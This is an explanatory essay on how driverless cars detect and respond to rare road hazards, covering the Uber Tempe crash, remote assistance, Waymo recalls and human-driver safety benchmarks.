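According to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Nekrasov's team also adapted methods built for camera images to lidar data, which gave later researchers a baseline for comparison. One score used on STU is average precision. Precision is the share of flagged points that belong to an unknown object, and the score averages it over settings from strict to lenient.

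Unknown objects are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can make most of a detector's alarms false. If 1,000 of a million lidar points belong to unknown objects, a detector that finds 950 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other points will produce 9,990 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged points that belong to unknown objects, is then under 9%. A car wouldn't brake for a single point, since it can group neighbouring points and check them over several scans. Precision per point therefore can't be converted into needless stops per mile, but it does show why engineers worry about cars that brake for nothing.

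Newer methods try to learn to detect unknown objects without having examples of them. *Relative Energy Learning* mentions one that creates artificial unknowns by resizing familiar objects. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes a network that learns a typical pattern for each known category and picks out objects that match none of them.

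### The Uber crash in Tempe

A car may detect an object in plenty of time and still hit it because its software depends too much on classifying the object correctly. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. This is the sequence set out in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

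| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
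| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Every time Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road from left to right. It treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in front of the car. Uber's designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

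She was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected her. At the strongest braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, the car could have stopped in about 29 metres.

By the time the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, so that the software could check the hazard and look for a way round it, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard if it could not avoid the crash. The car hit her at 39 mph. If the car could have applied the maximum permitted braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her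 at under 20 mph, but a separate limit on how quickly braking could build up would have prevented most of that reduction.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changed, and to brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a collision.

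Uber's engineers accepted a threshold that could miss some real emergencies because they counted on a person to catch them. That person had looked away, much as the Google employee on the freeway had in 2013. A driverless car has no human driver to compensate for a braking system that its builders have restricted.

### Practising on rare scenes and reasoning about them

Simulation lets developers show a car many more strange scenes than it will meet on test drives. Simulators built from recorded drives have trouble producing anything the fleet hasn't seen, but newer ones use generative models trained on large amounts of video. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo's examples included an elephant in the road and a tornado.

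A simulation includes a rare hazard, such as an elephant on the road, only if somebody asks for it. The simulated camera and lidar data must also resemble what real sensors would record, and few companies have recordings of such encounters to check the data against.

Another approach is to give the car a planner that reasons in language. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from late 2025, produces a written explanation along with the path it chooses. Such a planner might cope better with the yellow tape around an emergency scene, because text about fires and crime scenes connects the tape with people who don't want traffic there. An ordinary obstacle detector cannot make that connection. But the written reasons may not be what determined the path. The planner also needs a fallback for when it has no time to reason or reaches no clear answer.

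### Slowing down when unsure

All of these methods work better if the car can tell when it does not recognise something. Koopman illustrates the difficulty with training data that form two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. Data from a frozen road would lie far outside both clusters, so a check for unfamiliar data might catch it. Data from a damp road would lie between them, and the software may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet. In his slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), Koopman adds the example of a "standing pedestrian traveling 20 mph", presumably somebody on an electric scooter. Standing people and objects moving at 20 mph are both common, but software may not expect a standing person to move at that speed.

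Developers can train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But if all the networks were trained on the same data, they may agree on the wrong answer when they encounter something missing from that data.

Overconfidence is harmful when the threshold is as low as 2%. Suppose the software estimates a 1% chance that certain objects are solid, so the car drives on, but 10% of them are solid. If a collision is still 50 times as bad as needless braking, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 from driving on and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from braking. The car makes the wrong choice because the software's probability is wrong, even though the rule is sound.

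Slowing gently is often better than driving on or braking hard, because it gives the car time to examine the object. At 45 mph, with the object 60 metres away, a car that keeps its speed has about 1.6 seconds before it must brake at 7 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it immediately starts slowing at 2 metres per second squared, it has about 2.5 seconds, and the driver behind gets some warning. By then the car has slowed to about 34 mph, so a collision would also be less severe.

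Extra time helps only if something changes in the meantime. A bag may blow away, and the lidar will get more reflections from a lump of metal as the car approaches. But if the car can't interpret a police officer's gesture after one second, it may still be unable to after ten.

### Asking a person for advice

Driverless-car companies use remote assistance when a car encounters something it does not recognise. A person elsewhere looks at what the car's sensors show and gives advice, but does not drive the car.

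Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's account of how its human agents help its cars. The agents answer specific questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can use or reject the answer. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

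Waymo's fleet drove over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. Seventy remote agents working without a break would have had about ten seconds for each mile, while a car in a city takes minutes to drive one. This supports Waymo's statement that its agents are not secretly driving. But the same seventy agents could have handled a 30-second request every three miles, so we can't tell from the staffing how often the cars need help.

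All seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey asked for that figure declined to disclose it, according to his staff's investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla said its remote staff could also drive a car directly, at up to 10 mph. About half of Waymo's remote agents worked overseas, where the company required a local driving licence rather than an American one.

Markey's staff were especially worried about delays in the connection. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres before a reply can arrive. The person's thinking time adds a much longer delay. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene, and a car at 45 mph covers 400 metres in 20 seconds. Remote assistance is therefore too slow for deciding what to do about a pale object three seconds away. The car must first make itself safe,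 usually by slowing or stopping, and then request help.

Koopman nevertheless argues that remote assistance decides whether driverless cars are safe in rare situations. In his view, companies have found that there are too many edge cases to train for and have quietly turned to people for the common sense their software lacks. Outside tightly restricted conditions, he thinks, driverless taxis aren't yet viable without this help. He gives four requirements for it to work:

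- The car must know when to ask.
- The assistant must understand the situation, which may include events before the call.
- The assistant needs enough time and authority to resolve it.
- The company must keep the assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often has no way to catch them.

The last requirement seems the hardest to reconcile with the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car that requests a person's help because it can't determine whether a traffic light is red also can't check that person's answer.

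NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so the human drivers nearby did no better, but the Waymo had correctly stopped before it received the agent's answer. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes another case, in which a mistaken remote command sent a Waymo car into a junction. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to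 the car, though there were no reports of injuries.

Koopman overstates his case when he writes that in a very real sense every driverless-car incident in the news is a failure of one of his four requirements. Any car that doesn't ask for help in time fails the first requirement, so almost any mistake counts. But remote assistants could not have helped with a hazard that appeared one second before impact. His case is much stronger for situations that develop slowly, such as roadworks or an emergency scene, where the car can wait for an answer and a wrong answer can do real harm.

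The companies told Markey that their cars can do all the driving safely without remote help. This may be compatible with what Koopman says, because a car that stops whenever it is confused might well avoid crashes, although nobody could run a taxi service that way. The companies' claim depends on stopping being safe.

### When stopping is the hazard

When a car can't safely go on, it is designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping, preferably at the side of the road. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often do this when a remote assistant can't be reached in time. Stopping works well if a sensor fails on a quiet street, but the safest place to stop depends on what is happening around the car, which the car may have failed to recognise.

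On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In a recall filing in November, Cruise told NHTSA that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and moved the car out of traffic. Pulling over is reasonable after a side scrape, but this car should have stayed where it was. Its software had lost track of the person it had just hit.

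Stopping can also fail when too many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars stood waiting for an answer in streets that were already jammed.

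*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted to a state regulator, cites Waymo figures showing that the company's 829 cars in the area stalled for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times. In 96% of cases, the car moved off by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63.

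Such a backlog can arise suddenly, and a company could test its cars one at a time for years without seeing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each need one minute of help after every 20 minutes of driving. On average 38 agents are busy, so a staff of 70 can easily cope. If the lights go out and each car needs help after every two minutes of driving, answering promptly would take 267 agents. With only 70, each car waits more than eight minutes for help and so spends most of its time standing still.

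Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

The effect on emergency services was more serious. One Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another to make room for more fire engines, and a third blocked a crew on its way to a different fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because empty cars were still standing in the road.

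SFMTA acknowledged that it could not easily separate the cars' effect on traffic from that of the power cut, which would have caused jams anyway. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours and recorded three cases of interference by Waymo cars, though city staff had more urgent work that day than reporting such cases.

Incidents like these are a problem for judging driverless cars by deaths per mile. If a patient dies because a stationary car held up the ambulance, the death will not normally appear in road-death statistics, since there was no crash. A fleet whose cars stop whenever they are uncertain could improve its crash record while shifting some of the risk to other people. Human drivers also block ambulances, but they can usually see the flashing lights and pull onto the pavement.

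In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" That is surely right for a company with thousands of cars in large cities, because its fleet will constantly meet fire engines on calls, even though any one car may seldom do so.

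### Updating the whole fleet

Driverless cars have an advantage over human drivers because a company can change the behaviour of every car it owns with a software update. When one person works out how to get through a junction with no lights, other drivers learn nothing from it. In November 2026, for example, Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that the company handled the recall through a software update.

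An update can spread a new mistake just as widely, and it may not fix the old one. The Austin car passed the school bus a month after Waymo told NHTSA of a recall to update its software for that problem. Koopman wants companies to correct an edge case the first time they see it, without waiting for an embarrassing news story, and to plan in advance for a surge of requests during an earthquake or hurricane.

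After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages. With fewer requests, another backlog is less likely, but the cars will cross more dark junctions without human confirmation.

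## What have driverless fleets failed to anticipate?

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and fix it, a process known as a recall. For driverless cars, the fix is usually a software update, and Waymo has often finished it before filing the report. These reports describe situations that Waymo's cars handled badly on public roads, after testing had either missed the problem or failed to cure it. Waymo filed at least eight between February 2024 and November 2026:

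| Filed | Hazard (vehicles recalled) | Known events | Injuries | Diagnosed cause | Fix | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Towed vehicle (444) | 2 collisions, Dec 2023 | None | Wrong prediction of how a truck towed at an angle would move | Software, by 12 Jan 2024 | Not in later recalls |
| June 2024 | Utility pole (672) | 1 collision, May 2024 | None | Low "damage score" for the pole, and no road edge on the map | Software and map, by 6 June 2024 | Not in later recalls |
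| May 2025 | Gates and chains (1,212) | 16 collisions, Dec 2022 to Dec 2024 | None | Poor detection of the barrier or poor response to it | Software, by 26 Dec 2024 | Less likely, according to Waymo |
| Dec 2025 | Stopped school buses (3,067) | 12 citations and 1 other event, Sept to Nov 2025 | None | An update led cars to move off so as not to block the bus | Software, by 17 Nov 2025 | Yes |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads (3,791) | 1, April 2026 | None mentioned (car empty) | Car slowed for the water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix pending in May | Unknown |
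| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones (3,871) | 13, April and May 2026 | None mentioned | Cars missed the zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards | Software, by 29 June 2026 | Yes |
| Nov 2026 | Closed freeway lanes (4,488) | 11, 1 Oct to 9 Nov 2026 | None | "Unusual circumstances" | No freeway driving; no final fix by 30 Nov | Repeats the June problem |
| Nov 2026 | Police hand signals (4,488) | 1 collision | Not stated | Officer temporarily obstructed | Software, by 6 Nov 2026 | Too early to tell |

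The number of vehicles rises mainly because Waymo's fleet grew. The number of recalls isn't a good measure of how many hazards the company missed, because it depends on when Waymo decides to file. Waymo recalled its cars two weeks after a single collision with a pole, but it didn't issue the recall for gates and chains until more than two years after the first collision listed. Recalls also don't cover every serious event. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and none of these eight recalls arose from it.

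### Trucks, poles and gates

The first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo came up behind, wrongly predicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which, like the other reports, gives the company's own account.

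The utility pole was a much more ordinary object. An empty car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole at 8 mph. Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, explains that the poles stood level with the road, not up on a curb. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four things had to be true at once:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
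- The software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

A damage score appears to be an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do, a judgement the car also has to make about a plastic bag. Here the car saw the pole but misjudged the harm. An engineer could have listed "utility pole" as a hazard years earlier and still not foreseen that a car would detect one and make this error.

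NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that Waymo had already identified collisions with barriers such as gates and chains as an area for improvement, and was working on updates, when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. NHTSA cited seven collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more. In the terms of ISO 21448, this hazard was in Area 2, known and dangerous, while the cars continued to carry passengers. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, two weeks before the final software release reached the whole fleet.

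### School buses and flooded roads

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's engineers obviously knew this, and the cars in the December 2025 recall stopped or began to stop, but then set off again too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict between two sensible rules. Waymo had designed its cars to wait for school buses, but also to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. A car using this software could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the school bus it was waiting for, and would drive on to get out of the way. The rule about not blocking buses was older than the update and had not caused this behaviour before, so Waymo had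 created the problem by changing another part of the system.

The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo identified the first known event on 22 September, and every car had the fix by 17 November. But cars continued to pass stopped buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars into whether the fix had failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

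The later violations may not all have had the same cause. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the car stopped correctly, then drove on because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The fix for the August software could not have prevented that. In its earlier investigation, NHTSA had asked about cars that passed a bus while it was preparing to load children, while it was loading them, as loading ended, or at any time when the stop arm was out. A car that handled one of these stages correctly could still fail at another.

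The flooding recall also involved a hazard that the car had detected. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car identified the water as possibly impassable and carried on at reduced speed. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (2026) says the software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water". Slowing down is a good general response to uncertainty, but it doesn't help much if the car then drives into a flood. Waymo's immediate remedy was to change its maps and weather rules so that its cars would avoid fast roads when those roads were likely to flood. This narrows the operational design domain but doesn't make the cars better at judging water.

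### The freeway closures

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company started offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In the first incident covered by the June recall, on 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same in Phoenix on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures, so a car could in principle have had information about them before it set off.

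Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars more aware of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both.

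The June update was meant to deal with both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down if they detected they might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

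The problem had returned by 1 October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between then and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

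Three more cars were involved in closed-lane incidents on 9 November. Two days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions".

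Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Phoenix, Miami, Austin, the Bay Area and Los Angeles), the second such halt of 2026. The company said the Route 101 events had involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It had no final remedy when it filed the recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November. It continued to drive on city streets, and to test on freeways with a specialist in the car.

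Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before it can get its freeway permission back, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV has set no timetable, and Waymo was still working on the fix on 30 November.

It's hard to tell whether the June update helped. The June recall lists 13 events over 38 days and the November recall lists 11 over 40 days. That suggests little improvement, but Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period and had more cars by autumn. A proper comparison would need the number of closures the cars passed correctly, which neither recall includes. Still, 11 events in under six weeks is a poor result for an update aimed at this problem.

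### Other companies

Waymo dominates this evidence largely because it drives far more than its American rivals. A company with a few hundred cars has fewer chances to meet a rare hazard, so having fewer recalls doesn't show that its software is better. Smaller fleets have had similar failures. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after one of its empty cars in Las Vegas wrongly predicted what a car pulling out from the side of the road would do and collided with it.

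Companies do not report events in China to NHTSA, the American regulator, so its files can't be used to judge how Chinese services perform there. Chinese media reported in August 2025 that a driverless taxi run by Baidu had fallen into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger aboard. The table above covers only Waymo, so the absence of Chinese services and Tesla's robotaxis is not evidence of how often they fail.

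### Were these hazards unforeseeable?

Most of the hazards that have caused trouble for driverless fleets were foreseeable. Any engineer would have listed school buses, floods, roadworks, gates and utility poles, and people had been asking since at least 2017 what a driverless car would do when a police officer waved it on. Only the towed pickup comes close to a hazard nobody would have thought of, and even then only its angle and position were unusual.

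The fleets failed to anticipate details, such as a pole that stood level with the road or an officer directing traffic who was briefly obstructed. The software handled these combinations of familiar things badly. This fits Koopman's example of the stop-sign pole better than the popular picture of a car baffled by an object it has never seen. In the school-bus and flood cases, the car had even recognised the hazard but then chose the wrong action.

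However, the hazards look more familiar in hindsight than they were, because a label like "construction zone" covers thousands of layouts of cones, signs, lights and temporary lanes. It's more useful to ask whether one fix handles many of these layouts. The June update was meant to cover freeway construction zones in general, but it evidently missed many of them.

That record could support the heavy-tail argument. If each closure differs from the last in some way that matters to the software, engineers will keep fixing the layouts they have seen and the cars will keep failing on new ones. But the record could also come from an ordinary engineering gap, such as one weakness in how the software weighs cones against other hazards, which the June update only partly corrected. In that case the autumn failures should share a cause with those in the spring, whereas a heavy tail should produce failures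 with mostly new causes. Waymo's public explanation, that the closed-lane events arose from unusual circumstances, doesn't establish which is true.

The table contains 57 events of seven kinds if we count the two collisions with the towed pickup as one event and merge the two freeway recalls into one kind. Four kinds appear only once: the pickup, the pole, the flood and the hand signals. A rough Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is therefore 4/57, or about 7%. The estimate rises to about 9% if we also count each day's batch of freeway events as one event, since they may have shared a cause. Either way, most of the events are repeats, unlike in Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise.

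This is weak evidence against the heavy tail, because repeated failures are more likely to lead to a recall. A car that does something odd once, harmlessly, may never appear in NHTSA's files. The estimate does suggest that Waymo already knew about its most visible problems of 2025 and 2026. With school buses and freeway closures, Waymo had trouble making a fix work, and a longer list of hazards would not have helped much.

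The school-bus recall is the clearest case of an engineering gap. A software change caused cars to mishandle a situation covered in every American driver's handbook, and Waymo didn't catch the error in testing before release. The freeway closures seem to me only partly an engineering gap, since roadworks vary enormously, but the Phoenix closures were planned and had signs.

### Few injuries, but a shared flaw

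Waymo's main defence is that these failures did very little harm. The eight recalls involved 20 known collisions, 19 of which injured nobody. Claims Journal's report doesn't say whether anyone was hurt in the other, which involved hand signals. In the school-bus filing, Waymo also argued that a car driving past a stopped bus could still detect a child and brake, because the relevant sensors and software were working normally. The company also says its crash rates are far below those of human drivers.

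This is a reasonable defence, but a short run of events without a collision can't show that an error is harmless. None of the 11 events in the November freeway recall led to a collision. If each event had a 24% chance of ending in one, the chance of getting through all 11 without a collision would be 0.76¹¹, or about 5%. The record is therefore compatible with any collision rate up to nearly one in four incursions. The evidence is weaker still if cars that entered the same closure faced the same conditions. The DMV was worried about people working on foot beside fast traffic, where a single collision could kill several of them.

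The other concern is that every car in a fleet runs much the same software. In each of the six filings up to June 2026, Waymo reported that all the recalled vehicles had the defect. Two cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes because both made the same error. The freeway events were also clustered. If the three Route 101 cars are among the eight autumn incidents, as the dates suggest, 18 of the 24 events happened on four days.

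Sharing a flaw does not by itself raise the average number of crashes. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a road closure each week, and each has a 1% chance of driving into it. If their mistakes are independent, the number that do so will average 10 a week and usually fall between 4 and 16. Now suppose the cars handle closures perfectly except in one week out of 100, when an unusual layout causes all 1,000 to drive in. The average is still 10 a week, but all the failures happen in the same week.

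The second fleet would be much harder to judge from its record. After 50 weeks there would be a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that it had never entered a closure, and the company could truthfully report no failures. The first fleet would already have about 500 failures, enough to estimate its failure rate fairly well. Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Human drivers share weaknesses too, as pile-ups in fog show, but they vary much more in how they drive than the cars in a driverless fleet do. A given number of miles is therefore weaker evidence about a fleet's rare failures than the same number driven by thousands of different people is about theirs.

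A reader of Koopman's newsletter asked him whether it would be worth accepting worse behaviour in a few rare situations if far fewer people died overall. Koopman answered that it would take years to know the overall effect at scale, and that until then the public would compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time. He said society would demand this comparison, but didn't claim it was the best way to minimise harm. California's decision fits his prediction, since the DMV acted on specific incursions even though nobody had been hurt.

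One advantage of a shared flaw is that the company can take the whole fleet out of the dangerous situation at once. Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in five markets within days of the California order. No authority could similarly keep every human driver who might miss a lane closure off the freeways.

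## Why use human drivers as the standard, and which human drivers?

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into roadworks, so a regulator can't judge from a list of Waymo's mistakes whether its cars should be on the road. Supporters of a human benchmark would compare the harm the cars do with the harm human drivers do over the same distance. The result depends a good deal on which human drivers they choose.

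### The case for the benchmark

The argument starts from how society treats human drivers. An examiner passes a learner after a short drive without asking her to list every hazard she might meet, so it's hard to see why an incomplete list should disqualify a driverless car.

A driving examiner can rely on the record of millions of people who passed much the same test. A learner who can park and give way almost certainly also knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, but nobody can assume this of software. The comparison with learners therefore shows that a complete list of hazards is unnecessary, but not that a short test is enough for a driverless car, which needs a driving record of its own.

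A measured rate of harm also has an advantage over any list of hazards, because it includes harm from hazards nobody listed. If a car kills someone because of an object its engineers never imagined, the death still counts. However, the rate covers only hazards the fleet has met, and only harm that somebody records. It may miss a flaw that appears in one week out of 100, and it will usually miss a patient who dies in an ambulance that a driverless car delayed.

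The last premise is that rejecting a safer driver because it is imperfect leads to more deaths. At the 2025 American rate, 10 billion miles of human driving cause about 110 deaths. If driverless cars would cause 55 over the same distance, a regulator who keeps them off the road until they are flawless allows 55 more people to die. These deaths attract less attention than a robotaxi crash because nobody can say which of the 110 people would have lived.

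### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves, two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tried to put numbers on this premise in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017). Their model compares annual road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions, including how much people will drive, how quickly they will adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and how fast they improve.

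Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, used it to compare two policies. One allowed the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The researchers examined 500 possible futures, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017):

| | Early deployment | Late deployment |
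|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In a rough calculation, most of the difference comes after 2035. If annual deaths would otherwise stay constant, adoption and improvement are linear, and "nearly perfect" means 90% better, then by 2070 early deployment prevents 21 years' worth of American road deaths and late deployment prevents 10.8 years' worth. That ratio is close to RAND's. Only 1.4 of the 21 years' worth comes before 2035, when the cars are still improving and few people have them.

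The 10% advantage at launch therefore hardly matters. If the first cars were 10% worse than human drivers but still became 90% better by 2035, the total saving would fall by less than 1%. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that allowing cars slightly less safe than human drivers might save more lives in the end, if developers used the early years to improve them quickly.

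If the early cars stayed 10% better than human drivers, they would prevent 2.4 years' worth of deaths by 2070, less than a quarter of what late deployment would prevent. The case for deploying early depends on the cars improving through use and taking much longer to reach the same standard without it.

Kalra and Groves found no scenario in which waiting to deploy driverless cars saved more lives in the long run than deploying them early. At best, waiting saved about as many, but only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they thought implausible. Over the first 15 years, early deployment saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they tried, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

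Something like the implausible case, in which a small fleet becomes much safer than human drivers, may have happened. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although its cars drive only about one in every 17,000 American miles. If a fleet that small can improve this much, there was less need to sell cars that were barely safer than people. The same record makes further delay look more harmful, provided that deaths fall along with injuries.

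Kalra thought regulators should probably set the threshold somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a backlash against an early crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths in the end. She also pointed out that there was no accepted way to tell, before widespread use, whether a car had reached a given threshold. Her husband was a co-founder of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said that he and his employers had no influence on the work.

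### Positive risk balance

Germany adopted a human benchmark as an ethical rule. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, with members from philosophy, law, engineering and the car industry. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) sets out 20 rules. Under the second, the state may license automated driving only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This criterion is now called positive risk balance.

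Under the third rule, risks that technology can't avoid are no reason to keep the cars off the road if the overall balance is positive. The commission therefore accepted that a licensed car might kill someone in a way nobody had foreseen.

Its other rules also require companies to prevent accidents wherever practically possible and to keep improving cars they have already delivered, so a positive balance is not sufficient. A company whose cars killed half as many people as human drivers would still break the rules if it failed to fix a dangerous fault when it reasonably could. This addresses a concern in RAND's 2016 article that an "at least as good" standard might encourage companies to make cars only as safe as the law required.

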